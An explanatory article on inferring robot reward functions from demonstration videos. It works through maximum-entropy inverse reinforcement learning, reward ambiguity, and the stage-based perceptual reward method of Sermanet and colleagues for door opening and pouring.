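# Learning reward functions from demonstrations: stages, progress and the limits of perceptual rewards

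## What demonstrations can and cannot say about a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a number called the reward scores the result, and the training algorithm changes the machine's behaviour to increase the total reward. Somebody has to write the rule that produces this number, which can be one of the hardest parts of the job when a robot observes the world through a camera. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to infer the rule from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or robot doing the task well. These videos are easy to make, but they leave much of the reward undetermined.

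### A robot and a door

Take a robot arm in front of a closed door. At each moment the world is in some state, which includes the angles of the arm's joints, the position of the handle and the angle of the door. The robot takes an action, say a set of torques for its motors, and the world moves to a new state. The rule by which the robot chooses actions from what it observes is its policy, and one execution of the task by a policy is a rollout. The reward function gives a number to each step. In the notation of Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ earns $R(s,a,s')$, and a whole rollout earns the return

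$$G=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where the discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

The simplest reward for the door is a test of success. *DoorGym* (Urakami, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2019), a simulator with randomly varied doors, counts an attempt as a success if the door swings at least 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) within 20 seconds. A reward of 1 for passing that test and 0 otherwise is sparse, meaning it is zero almost everywhere. An untrained arm moving at random will hardly ever open a door, so nearly all its attempts score zero, including the ones that came close. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a signal at the end of the task also cannot distinguish an action that advanced the task from one that undid earlier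 progress.

A dense reward gives feedback throughout a task, but someone had to choose every weight and bonus in the three examples here. For training, Urakami and colleagues use a dense reward with six weighted terms. Four are penalties with weight 1: two for the distance between fingertip and knob, one for a badly oriented gripper and one for motor effort. The other two are the door's angle, with weight 30, and the knob's angle, with weight 50. The door reward in *Learning to Compose Hierarchical Object-Centric Controllers for Robotic Manipulation* (2020) needs the angles of the handle and door panel, the gripper's distance from the handle and the contact forces, and it includes a bonus of 100. *The Power of the Senses* (2023) makes exploration easier still by starting the robot with the handle already in its gripper. The robot earns dense rewards for opening the door, plus 300 when the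 door opens.

A simulator provides the angles directly, but on a real door someone has to measure them. In *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016) used a motion sensor in the door handle for their comparison method. They saw no practical equivalent for their other task, pouring a liquid, because measuring the liquid or the tilt of the container would be complicated and the equipment would change how the scene looks.

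Replacing the sensor with a camera introduces estimation error. The best policy of Urakami and colleagues opened 95% of doors with a pull knob when the simulator supplied the knob's exact position, but only 48% when a neural network estimated the position from two camera views. For lever handles, the success rate fell from 68% to 29%. These estimates were inputs to the policy, not to its reward, but a hand-written reward that calculated distance from them would have the same error. A perceptual reward skips the explicit measurements and computes the score directly from the image.

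### Copying actions or inferring a reward

Behaviour cloning uses demonstrations without any reward. It treats the recording as a set of pairs, each a state and the action the demonstrator took in it, and trains the policy to predict the action from the state. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list among its notable successes ALVINN, a 1989 driving system, and a 1992 program that learned to fly in a flight simulator. Slides from Brown University (2024) give the standard criticism that the learned policy is not robust outside the limited range of states in the training data. A small error can take the robot into a state that no demonstrator visited, where it has no example to copy.

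Videos of people lack the actions that cloning requires. A phone recording of a hand turning a handle contains no motor torques, and even a record of the arm's muscle commands would be of little use to a robot with seven joints and a two-finger gripper. In Sermanet and colleagues' door experiment, the videos included no robot poses and the separate robot recordings included no images, so neither set had the paired images and poses needed to clone a camera-driven policy.

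A reward avoids this problem because it can score the result, such as an open door, regardless of who produced it. The robot can find its own movements by practice, provided that it has a score to practise against. The reward is also often a much shorter description of a task than the best policy for it, according to the McGill slides. Gleave and Toyer (2022) agree in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that stating the objective is often easier than spelling out the steps, but even putting a peg in a hole, they note, has a non-trivial reward function when the input is pixels. The proposal is therefore to learn the reward too.

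Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define inverse reinforcement learning as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would make the demonstrator's behaviour sensible.

### The maximum-entropy model

People are not optimal, of course. They fumble, and two people open the same door differently. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by giving every possible trajectory (a sequence of states from start to finish) a probability that depends on its summed reward. In the notation that Sermanet and colleagues use for video, where $s_t$ describes the frame at time $t$,

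$$P(s_1,\dots,s_T)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(s_t)\Big).$$

Two trajectories with the same total reward are equally likely. If one has a total of 5 and the other a total of 3, the first is $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as likely. The model therefore allows for mistakes, but makes them less likely the more reward they lose. Ziebart and colleagues derive the exponential form by considering all the distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrations' average features and choosing the one with the highest entropy, which is as close to uniform as those averages allow.

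Learning then means finding the reward under which the demonstrations are most probable. The constant $Z$ is the sum of the exponential term over every possible trajectory, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Because of $Z$, raising the reward of every trajectory by the same amount doesn't make the demonstrations more probable. A reward fits well only if it distinguishes the demonstrations from the other things the demonstrator could have done.

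Ziebart and colleagues could compute $Z$ because they knew the road network. They modelled the routes of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between them. Listing every route was impractical because the number of routes grows exponentially with their length, so they computed the sum with a recursion that works backwards from the destination. Routes predicted with the learned reward shared 78.8% of their distance with the drivers' real routes, compared with 72.4% for a model that always took the fastest route.

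Camera images have no such map. Sermanet and colleagues describe each frame by more than 1.4 million numbers, far too many for a table of states. $Z$ should also include only physically possible sequences (a door does not jump from shut to open between two frames), and nobody has a list of which images can follow which. The usual solution is to estimate $Z$ from samples. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) lets the robot act, treats its rollouts as a sample of all possible trajectories, and weights each one to correct for how likely the robot was to produce it. The estimate is good only if the sample includes trajectories that score highly under the current reward, so the method retrains the policy on that reward, collects new rollouts, updates the reward and repeats.

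They showed that this works on real robots, but the robot has to practise while the reward is being learned. With small batches, their objective frequently became unbounded until they mixed the demonstrations in with the robot's own samples. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) relates the procedure to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another learns to spot them, and Sermanet and colleagues expected it to share their well-known instability. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes estimating $Z$ with samples from a background policy. Sermanet and colleagues, in a method published in 2017, avoided the computation by assuming that every feature at every time step is independent of all the others.

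### Three rewards for the same videos

Besides the practical problem of computing $Z$, there is a logical problem that Ng and Russell call degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. Under a reward that is zero everywhere, the extreme case, every policy earns zero and is therefore optimal, including the demonstrator's. Ng and Russell proposed heuristics that pick, from the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from other policies.

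The door task gives less silly examples. Suppose all the videos show a hand going straight to the handle, turning it, and pulling the door open without letting go. Consider three scores, each running from 0 to 1: the door's angle, the closeness of the hand to the handle, and a clock showing how much of the allotted time has passed. All three start low and end high in every video. The table gives their final values in some invented rollouts.

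| How the rollout ends | Door open | Hand near handle | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand has pulled the door open, as in the videos | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The gripper rests on the handle and the door is shut | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The arm has not moved | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The forearm has pushed an unlatched door open | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The videos show only the first row, where the columns agree. The columns also agree in the strict sense that the demonstration is optimal under each reward. If the hand takes the shortest path to the handle and stays there, no policy can score higher on nearness to the handle. The clock reward gives every policy the same total, so every policy is optimal under it, as under the zero reward.

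In principle, the maximum-entropy model can do better than this. Under the clock, a trajectory in which the arm never moves is exactly as probable as one in which it opens the door, so the clock explains poorly why all the videos show open doors. Closeness to the handle has a milder form of the same problem, because it makes resting on the handle as likely as pulling. But these comparisons all depend on $Z$, and therefore on the trajectories that did not happen, so they can't be made with only successful videos and no model of what else was possible.

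Skalse and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity about the reward would remain even with unlimited data. If the demonstrator is noisy in the way the maximum-entropy family of models assumes, the policy determines the reward except for two kinds of change. One is potential-based shaping, which adds the change in some score between two states and never alters which policy is best. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the expected reward the same. Little ambiguity remains in this case because a noisy demonstrator eventually tries everything. Much more remains if the demonstrator is optimal and the observer sees only its trajectories. The reward is then effectively unconstrained in states the demonstrator never visits, except that it must not make leaving the visited states worthwhile.

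They also show that ambiguity can be harmless when the goal is to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. Most kinds of data are good enough for this, because all the rewards that fit lead to the same behaviour. But the theorem assumes a demonstrator who takes every optimal action some of the time. If resting a hand on the handle were as good as pulling it, a long enough record of that demonstrator would contain some resting, so the absence of resting is evidence that pulling is better. A dozen videos, all chosen because the door opened, cannot support that inference, which is why "hand near handle" still fits them.

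The guarantee also no longer holds when the environment changes, and switching from a human arm to a robot arm is a large change. Skalse and colleagues note that when two environments lead to very different states, the learned reward depends mostly on the assumptions built into the learning algorithm. They also prove that small differences can be as bad. For any state and action whose consequences differ between the two environments, some reward that fits the first environment perfectly can take any expected value in the second. This result requires a reward that depends on the next state as well as the current one, so it does not apply directly to a score computed from the current image alone. The point about unfamiliar states does apply, and a robot in training spends much of its time in such states, gripping the handle at a bad angle, letting it spring back or stalling halfway. If the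 score happens to be high in one of these states, the policy can learn to stay there, which is a form of reward hacking.

Adding successful videos of the same kind would not help much. Gleave and Toyer suggest asking people to compare pairs of attempts, which can cover behaviour that no demonstrator would show but requires more work from those people. Skalse and colleagues expect that data from several different environments would also narrow the set of possible rewards.

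### What "unsupervised" covers

Sermanet and colleagues use "unsupervised" in their title in the narrow sense that nobody marks where one stage of the task (a step such as "handle turned") ends and the next begins, or attaches a reward to any frame. People marked the stages in their videos only to check the results afterwards.

People still choose the task and record it going well, in about a dozen phone videos for each task, with 11 in the training set for pouring. Someone who keeps a video because the liquid ended up in the glass has already judged it a success. People also set the number of segments into which the algorithm cuts each video.

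The largest contribution comes from Inception, an image network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by category. Sermanet and colleagues pass each frame through this network, and each layer produces a list of numbers called an embedding. The early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and the last layers to whole classes of object. Two pictures with similar content tend to have similar embeddings even when their pixels differ because of the light or the colour of the door. The method uses the middle and upper layers without further training, and Sermanet and colleagues credit these pretrained features for the small number of videos they need. When the videos fit many rewards, the features also help determine which one the algorithm finds, although they were learned by classifying photographs of objects and not from robots or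 the task of opening doors.

Sermanet and colleagues also started their robot with a policy that came from a person guiding the arm through an imperfect version of the movement. They made sure that this policy opened the door about 10% of the time. A robot that starts with such a policy already reaches the handle and sometimes succeeds. Compared with a robot that starts with random motion, it therefore meets fewer of the strange states in which the videos don't determine the reward.

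## The 2017 method, from videos to a trained robot

Sermanet and colleagues presented their method at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2017. It turns about a dozen phone videos into a reward. An image network converts each frame into numbers, a search cuts each video into stages, and a separate classifier learns to recognise each stage. The reward is a weighted sum of the classifiers' outputs, and a robot arm then practises to increase it. Most of the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

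### Fitting means and variances

The Inception network takes a picture of 299 by 299 pixels and passes it through a series of layers, each of which outputs a grid. Every position in a grid covers a patch of the picture, and the numbers at that position, called activations, measure how strongly various patterns appear in the patch. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) lists grids of 35 by 35 positions, then 17 by 17 with 768 numbers per position, then 8 by 8 with first 1,280 and finally 2,048.

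Sermanet and colleagues say they use every activation from the first 35-by-35 grid onwards, 1,453,824 in total. But five of the 17-by-17 grids and three of the 8-by-8 grids already contain exactly that many, so the total can't include the 35-by-35 grids. The discrepancy probably matters little to the results, but anyone rebuilding the method has to choose between the description and the total.

The next step is to get a reward out of these numbers without computing $Z$, the maximum-entropy model's sum over every possible trajectory. Sermanet and colleagues manage this with two assumptions. They treat every sequence of frames as physically possible, and they treat each feature at each time step as independent of all the other features and all the other time steps. The probability of a video $\tau$ then splits into a product,

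$$p(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{Z_{it}}\exp\big(R_i(s_{it})\big),$$

where $s_{it}$ is the value of feature $i$ in frame $t$. Each $Z_{it}$ now concerns a single number instead of a whole video. If the reward for a feature is quadratic,

$$R_i(s)=-\frac{(s-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2},$$

then each factor is a Gaussian (the bell curve), whose constant is simply $\sigma_i\sqrt{2\pi}$. The best-fitting $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature over the demonstration frames. Learning the reward therefore takes one pass through the videos, and the robot does not have to practise while it happens.

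Sermanet and colleagues call the approximation "quite drastic". In this simplest version of the model, a demonstration with its frames shuffled is exactly as probable as the original. Neighbouring activations often respond to the same door handle, and the model counts each of them as separate evidence. They argue that a more flexible model would overfit by learning accidental details of the few available videos. Naive Bayes classifiers, which make the same independence assumption, are a standard choice for the same reason.

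A more practical defect of using a single Gaussian per feature is that it can also give the highest reward to a value that never occurs in the demonstrations. Suppose one feature responds to the dark gap beside an opening door and takes the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 over six frames. The reward is highest at the mean, about 0.48, so a robot training on it would aim for something between a closed door and an open one. Sermanet and colleagues therefore fit a separate set of Gaussians to each stage of the task, so they need to know where the stages begin and end.

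### Cutting a video into stages

The algorithm looks for stages in which the frames resemble each other. For any proposed set of cuts, it computes the standard deviation of each feature within each segment, averages over the features, and then averages over the segments. It chooses the cuts that make the final average smallest. A person sets the number of segments and a minimum length for each.

With the six frames above, two segments and a minimum length of two frames, only three cuts are possible.

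| Cut after frame | Standard deviation before the cut | Standard deviation after the cut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.320 | 0.185 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.292 | 0.050 | 0.171 |

The smallest average is 0.047, so the cut falls after frame 3, where the feature jumps. A wrong cut groups at least one open-door frame with closed-door frames, or the reverse, and a single misplaced frame raises its segment's standard deviation about sixfold.

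The rule only finds a clear boundary when the feature jumps, though. If the feature rose steadily through 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the three possible cuts would give averages of 0.162, 0.163 and 0.162, and the choice would be almost arbitrary. A glass filling at a constant rate is more like this series than the first. When Sermanet and colleagues cut the pouring videos into two segments, the boundary usually fell where the glass was about half full, partway through a continuous process rather than at the end of a distinct step.

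For more than two segments, the algorithm is recursive. It tries every allowed position for the first cut and, for each one, calls itself to find the best cuts in the rest of the video. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of cuts. Without a minimum segment length, a 200-frame video would have 199 places for one cut, 19,701 ways to place two and about 1.3 million ways to place three.

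Sermanet and colleagues write that dynamic programming, the usual shortcut for such a search, does not apply here because the best later cuts depend on the earlier ones. This seems wrong for the cost they describe. When the number of segments is fixed, minimising the average also minimises the sum, and the segments before a cut at frame 50 add the same amount to the sum wherever the later cuts fall. A program can therefore solve each remaining stretch of video once and reuse the answer. *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (2020), which reviews methods for finding abrupt changes in a series, describes an exact dynamic-programming method from 1989 whose running time is proportional to the maximum number of cuts times the square of the series' length.

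The paper's remedy is a greedy version, which finds the best single cut in the whole video, then the best cut inside each of the two pieces, and so on. It is much faster and, according to the paper, gives sensible results, but it can never move a cut once it has made one. For three segments, the procedure as printed also always divides the earlier of the two pieces, even if the later piece varies more.

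Both versions give a segment of two frames the same weight as a segment of two hundred, whereas the Gaussian model would weight them by length. They also process each video separately. The second segment of one video corresponds to the second segment of another only because everyone performed the steps in the same order, and the method cannot detect if someone did not. Later methods find stages from other cues.

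Sermanet and colleagues checked the cuts against stages that people had marked in the same videos. They measured the overlap between each automatic segment and the matching human one by dividing the number of frames in both by the number in at least one. If a person marks frames 1 to 50 and the algorithm marks frames 1 to 40, the overlap is 40/50, or 80%. For comparison, they also cut the videos at random and kept the resulting segments in order.

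| Task | Stages | Ordered random cuts | Automatic cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 2 | 52.5% | 76.1% |
| Door | 3 | 55.4% | 66.9% |
| Pouring | 2 | 65.9% | 91.6% |
| Pouring | 3 | 52.9% | 58.8% |

Random cuts do fairly well because the stages in these videos are of similar length. With two stages, the automatic cuts beat random ones by about 25 percentage points on both tasks. With three stages, the advantage falls to 11.5 points for the door and 5.9 for pouring. In pouring, the automatic cuts do better on the first stage (79.7% against 46.2%) but worse on the third (48.6% against 66.3%). Sermanet and colleagues suggest that each task contains one strong visual change and that the other steps are subtler. This fits the arithmetic above, since a rule based on jumps will find the one large jump and place the remaining cuts on weak evidence.

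The human labels are not an absolute standard either. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that people could divide each task in several ways, and they found by eye that dividing pouring into four segments often made the most sense.

### Recognising a stage in a single frame

The segmentation needs a complete video, but a robot in training needs a score for the current frame. The method therefore uses the segments as labels to train a classifier. For the stage "door open", the frames in that segment of every video are positive examples, and all other frames are negative. Sermanet and colleagues tried two kinds of classifier.

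One of them keeps only 32 of the 1,453,824 features. It first rescales every feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training videos, and then gives feature $i$ the score

$$z_i=\alpha\,\lvert\mu_i^{+}-\mu_i^{-}\rvert-(\sigma_i^{+}+\sigma_i^{-}),$$

where $\mu_i^{+}$ and $\sigma_i^{+}$ are its mean and standard deviation over the positive frames, $\mu_i^{-}$ and $\sigma_i^{-}$ are the same quantities over the negative frames, and $\alpha$ is 5. A high score goes to a feature that differs strongly between the stage and the rest of the video and varies little within either. The door-gap feature from the six-frame example scores about 9.6. A feature that flickers in the same way throughout the video has equal means and standard deviations of 1, so it scores −2. For each stage the method keeps the 32 features with the highest scores.

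The reward for the stage is then supposed to be the logarithm of a Gaussian over those 32 features. The printed formula is

$$R_g(s_t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{(s_{i_jt}-\mu_{i_jt}^{+})^2}{\sigma_{i_jt}^{+}},$$

where $M$ is 32 and $i_j$ is the $j$-th feature on the list. This can't be right as it stands, because it is a distance and it grows as the frame looks less like the stage. In the six-frame example, using the original values for simplicity, the open-door stage has a mean of 0.833 and a standard deviation of 0.047. The formula gives an open-door frame with the value 0.8 a reward of about 0.02 and a closed-door frame with the value 0.1 a reward of about 11.4. A robot that maximised it would keep the door shut. The logarithm of a Gaussian has a minus sign in front, and it divides by twice the variance instead of the standard deviation. The missing minus sign is presumably a slip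 in the text and not in the software, since the rewards that Sermanet and colleagues plot do go up when the door opens.

The other classifier is logistic regression on all 1,453,824 activations. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the frame belongs to the stage. A dozen videos of 300 frames each would give 3,600 frames for setting almost one and a half million weights, so very many weight settings would separate the training frames perfectly.

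Neither classifier is trained on failed attempts, because the negative frames come from other moments of the same successful videos. Any feature that reliably accompanies the last stage of a good demonstration can therefore be among the 32 selected or get a large weight. In the videos, for example, a hand that has moved to the left of the frame may predict an open door as well as the gap beside the door does.

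Sermanet and colleagues tested the classifiers on new videos. They counted a stage as present when its classifier's output was above 0.5, and measured the overlap with human labels as before. This time, the baseline was a random yes or no for each frame.

| Task | Stages | Random answers | 32 features | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 2 | 33.6% | 72.4% | 75.0% |
| Door | 3 | 25.5% | 52.9% | 53.6% |
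| Pouring | 2 | 31.1% | 65.4% | 69.2% |
| Pouring | 3 | 25.1% | 40.0% | 49.6% |

The classifiers achieve roughly twice the overlap of random answers, but random answering is a very weak baseline. If the marked stages together cover each video exactly once, a classifier that answered yes to every frame would average 50% overlap with two stages and 33% with three. The two-stage classifiers do clearly better than that, but the 32-feature classifier for pouring in three stages does only a little better.

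Logistic regression has the higher average in every row. For the door, it leads by 2.6 points with two stages and 0.7 with three, less than its reported spreads of 5.5 and 4.7 points. For pouring, it leads by 3.8 points with two stages and 9.6 with three, more than its spreads of 2.0 and 8.0. The 32-feature method has no spread because it involves no randomness. The averages also don't show the large differences between stages. For pouring in three stages, logistic regression raises the overlap on the first stage from 32.9% to 72.5%, but its overlap on the second is 37.2%, slightly below the 38.8% for random answers.

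### One score from several stages

A robot halfway through a task does not know which stage it is supposed to be in, so Sermanet and colleagues combine the stage rewards into a single function of the current image:

$$R(a)=\sum_{i=2}^{n}2^{\,i-1}R_i(a),$$

where $a$ stands for the activations and $n$ for the number of stages. The sum leaves out the first stage because that is the resting position in which every demonstration starts. With three stages the weights are 2 and 4, and with four they are 2, 4 and 8.

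Each weight is larger than all the earlier ones together. If every stage reward runs from 0 to 1, a frame that fully matches the last stage alone earns more than one that matches every earlier stage but not the last. The intermediate stages still add some reward, so a robot that has only reached the handle earns more than one waving in the air. Suppose a trial lasts 100 time steps. An arm that grips the handle at step 20 and stays there earns 2 for each of the remaining 80 steps, or 160. An arm that grips it at step 20 and has the door open from step 60 earns 2 for each of 40 steps and then 4 for each of the last 40, or 240 in all.

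The accompanying plots don't match the formula. For a three-stage pouring task, they show each stage reward running from 0 to 1 and the combined reward from 0 to 2, but the printed weights would allow a maximum of 6. An unweighted sum would give the plotted range, as would weights of 1 and 2 if the two stages never registered at full strength together. A different overall scale wouldn't affect the robot's training, because the learning algorithm adjusts to it, but the ratio between the stages does matter, and an unweighted sum would remove the extra reward for finishing. The 32-feature reward must also involve some unprinted rescaling to bring it into the range from 0 to 1, because the logarithm of a Gaussian has no lower limit.

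Sermanet and colleagues tested the combined score on deliberately difficult videos. The pouring videos included a glass that was already full and a bottle with its cap on. The score was high from the start for the full glass, as it should be, since the score depends only on the current image. With the closed bottle, it mostly followed how full the glass was. In one video it started high although the glass was empty, and in several it dipped on the way up. For door opening, a score learned only from videos of human hands rose to its maximum when a robot arm opened the door. It also worked on a blue door and on a white door with a black handle, neither of which appeared in the training videos, and it stayed low when a hand reached for the handle and missed.

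Google has released the pouring videos under a Creative Commons licence that allows anyone to reuse them with attribution.

### Training the arm

Sermanet and colleagues ran the robot experiment on the door task, using an arm with seven joints, a two-finger gripper and a camera above its shoulder. The learning algorithm was a variant of PI² (policy improvement with path integrals) from *Path Integral Guided Policy Search* (Chebotar, Kalakrishnan and colleagues, 2016).

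Training starts from the hand-guided recording of the arm's positions. The policy is a list of motor commands with a correction for disturbances. At time step $t$ it applies the torques

$$u_t=K_tx_t+k_t+\text{noise},$$

where $x_t$ contains the joint angles and speeds, the fixed matrix $K_t$ pulls the arm back when something pushes it off course, and $k_t$ is a set of seven numbers, one per joint. The initial $k_t$ makes the arm follow the recorded path. In the experiments of Chebotar and colleagues the door movement had 100 time steps, so learning it meant adjusting 700 numbers and the size of the noise. Each round of PI² then goes as follows.

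1. The robot performs ten trials. The noise makes each one slightly different.
2. For every time step of every trial, the software passes the camera image through Inception and computes the reward.
3. For trial $i$ and time step $t$, it adds up the rewards from $t$ to the end of the trial. Call this sum $G_t^{(i)}$. Earlier rewards do not count, because the command at time $t$ could not have influenced them.
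4. It gives each trial a weight that grows exponentially with this sum, $w_t^{(i)}=\exp(\beta_tG_t^{(i)})\big/\sum_j\exp(\beta_tG_t^{(j)})$.
5. The new $k_t$ is the weighted average of the commands that the ten trials used at time $t$. Chebotar and colleagues also recalculate the noise from the same weights, so that exploration shrinks at moments when the successful trials agree.

For example, if three trials have reward sums of 10, 8 and 2 and $\beta_t$ is 0.5, their weights are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. If one joint's commands in those trials were 1, 2 and 5, the new command is about 1.3, close to that of the best trial. A larger $\beta_t$ would give the best trial nearly all the weight, and the policy could settle too early on a lucky attempt, while a smaller one would slow learning. The algorithm therefore chooses $\beta_t$ at each time step to keep the new policy within a set distance of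 the old one.

Because PI² doesn't calculate how a small change in a command would change the reward, it can cope with the sudden difference between touching a handle and missing it. But each new command is an average of commands the robot has just tried. If none of the ten trials gets near the handle, their average won't either. Chebotar and colleagues name this as a limitation. Their method usually needs a human demonstration for the basic shape of the movement, and they set the noise so that the robot touched the handle in at least 10% of its first trials.

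Sermanet and colleagues followed the same procedure, with the door in a different position or orientation from the one in the guided recording. As a baseline, they trained the arm with a reward that compares readings from a motion sensor on the door handle with those of a successful opening. The baseline policy also received the sensor's readings as part of its input. For the camera version, they removed the sensor from both the reward and the input. They varied the source of the reward videos (human or robot), the number of stages and the appearance of the door.

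After 11 rounds of ten trials, the arm opened the door consistently with the rewards from video. *Teaching Robots to Understand Semantic Concepts* (Levine and Sermanet, 2017) reports that the success rate rose from about 10% to 100%. If each trial lasted 100 steps at 20 steps a second, as in the earlier experiments, training took less than ten minutes of movement. The arm learned about as fast as it did with the sensor and sometimes faster, possibly because a camera can register a near miss, while a sensor on the handle registers nothing until the robot touches it.

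The policy thus started from a hand-guided movement that already worked about one time in ten, and the videos of people opening doors supplied only the reward. Sermanet and colleagues describe their results as the first to show a robot learning a complex manipulation skill directly from a video of a human, without labels. This is accurate only if "learning" means improving a movement that someone had already taught the robot by guiding its arm.

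The starting point also reduced what the reward had to do. All ten trials in a round were small variations on one path to the handle, and the reward only had to rank the ones that opened the door above those that did not. With the sensor reward and a door 5 centimetres from its original place, Chebotar and colleagues had reached 50% success after two updates and consistent success after three. So PI² can learn this task quickly as long as the reward separates success from failure near the demonstrated path. A classifier with an overlap of 50 to 75% could do that, but the result shows little about how the score behaves when the arm is far from that path. Sermanet and colleagues say they don't know how accurate a reward has to be in general.

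Each success rate also comes from only a few trials. If the final 100% refers to the ten trials of the last round, a policy that fails a quarter of the time would still succeed in all ten about 6% of the time.

### Conditions and failures

The trained policy takes joint angles and speeds as input. The camera is used only to compute the reward, so the arm would repeat the same movement if someone moved the door. Chebotar and colleagues had already used their sensor reward to train a neural network that did take camera images as input. Training started from five guided demonstrations, and the network opened the door in 93.3% of 30 random positions. Sermanet and colleagues argue that a reward from video could train such a network too, but they tested only the simpler policy.

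The reward depends on the camera staying in place. Each activation belongs to one position in the grid, so if the camera moves, the same handle activates a different set of numbers and the 32 selected features may correspond to the wall. For the same reason, the door has to appear at about the same place in the picture. Sermanet and colleagues cropped the robot's camera images to the door before passing them to the network, which removes most of the background but requires knowing the door's location in advance. Levine and Sermanet's post also introduces the same group's time-contrastive networks, which learn new features from video instead of reusing those of a photograph classifier.

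Someone also has to choose the number of stages, which affects the results. The door videos divide well into two stages, closed and open. With three, the middle stage is the hand on the handle, and its reward was noisy in some test videos and wrong in at least one. A hand covers a small part of the picture and looks different in each video, while an opening door changes a large area in a similar way every time. This weak signal is meant to guide the robot before it has moved the door. In the printed sum, the middle stage has half the weight of the final stage, so its errors can change the total by up to 2 out of 6.

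In one pouring test, the reward score stayed flat while liquid ran into the glass. Sermanet and colleagues suspect that this happened because the partly transparent liquid looked too much like the glass.

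## Dividing demonstrations into stages

The 2017 method cuts a video where the pictures change most. It detects a door opening but often misses a hand closing on a handle. A person also has to choose the number of stages. Some later methods need only the videos, but the more accurate ones have mostly needed people to mark where each step begins and ends.

### Cuts found from the data

*HIRL* (2016), a forerunner of the better-known SWIRL algorithm (sequential windowed inverse reinforcement learning), divides demonstrations into subtasks and builds a local reward for each one. To find the subtasks, it looks for stretches of movement that a single linear model describes well. In one example, a car must pull up and then back into a parking space. If the car pulls up badly, it misses the space only later, while backing in. A reward at the end therefore doesn't show which movement was wrong, but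 a separate reward for pulling up does. The current segment also serves as memory, because the car's position alone may not show whether it has already pulled up. With the same number of demonstrations, *HIRL* reports a higher success rate than inverse reinforcement learning without segments, especially when the robot observes only part of the state. But someone must first turn the demonstrations into suitable features.

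Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Visual Decomposer*, start from raw video and work backwards from the last frame. They use existing image networks such as VIP and R3M, whose training videos were short clips of people performing single actions. In such a clip, the distance between a frame's embedding and that of the final frame shrinks fairly steadily. In a longer video, the pattern should hold only as far back as the start of the last subtask. The method therefore looks for the latest frame $h$ before the goal frame $t$ that breaks it,

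$$d(o_h;o_t)<d(o_{h+1};o_t),$$

where $d$ is the distance between embeddings. Frame $h$ becomes the new goal, and the search continues backwards from there.

Suppose ten frames show a robot opening a drawer and then putting a charger into it, and the distances of frames 5 to 10 from the last frame are 3.5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The distance grows from frame 10 back to frame 6 and then drops at frame 5, so frame 5 becomes a subgoal. The variance rule chose an almost arbitrary cut for the feature in the previous section that rose steadily from 0 to 1. The distance rule would make no cut there, which is right for a single continuous action.

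The method doesn't need to be given the number of stages, and the search takes less than a tenth of a second once the network has encoded the frames. However, one noisy frame can also break the pattern, so Zhang, Li and colleagues smooth the distances and set a minimum interval between subgoals. A back-and-forth motion such as wiping a table could still produce false cuts. The subgoals are unnamed frames, and their number can vary between videos, so the third subgoal of one demonstration may not match the third of another.

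The detailed results from Zhang, Li and colleagues are for imitation. In a simulated kitchen, the robot had to operate four of seven objects in a given order. They trained on 16 orders and tested on eight others, with one demonstration of each new order to supply the subgoals. With VIP's embeddings, the share of runs that completed all four steps rose from 3.5% to 18.8%, and the average share of steps completed rose from 24% to 57%. Success on the 16 training orders hardly changed.

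For reinforcement learning, the reward at each step is the reduction in distance to the current subgoal, $d(o_t;g_i)-d(o_{t+1};g_i)$. When the distance falls below a threshold, the software switches to the next subgoal. In the reported experiments, this reward guided a simulated robot through multi-step kitchen tasks. The threshold is a likely point of failure. If it is too loose, the robot can move on before a drawer is open, and if it is too strict, a robot that opened the drawer slightly differently may never move on.

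### Simulator flags and subtask text

In a simulator, code can detect when a task reaches a new stage, such as when a handle has turned. In *DrS*, Mu, Liu and Su (2024) learned a dense reward from these stages, a sparse success reward and, when available, demonstrations. They tested it on three families of manipulation tasks with more than 1,000 variants. The learned rewards improved training on variants that weren't used to learn them, and on some tasks they worked about as well as rewards written by people.

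The method identifies stages from the full simulator state, as *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out. Doing the same with a real door would require the sensors that a perceptual reward is supposed to replace. The method also trains a separate discriminator for each stage, a network that learns to tell two kinds of behaviour apart and whose output serves as the reward.

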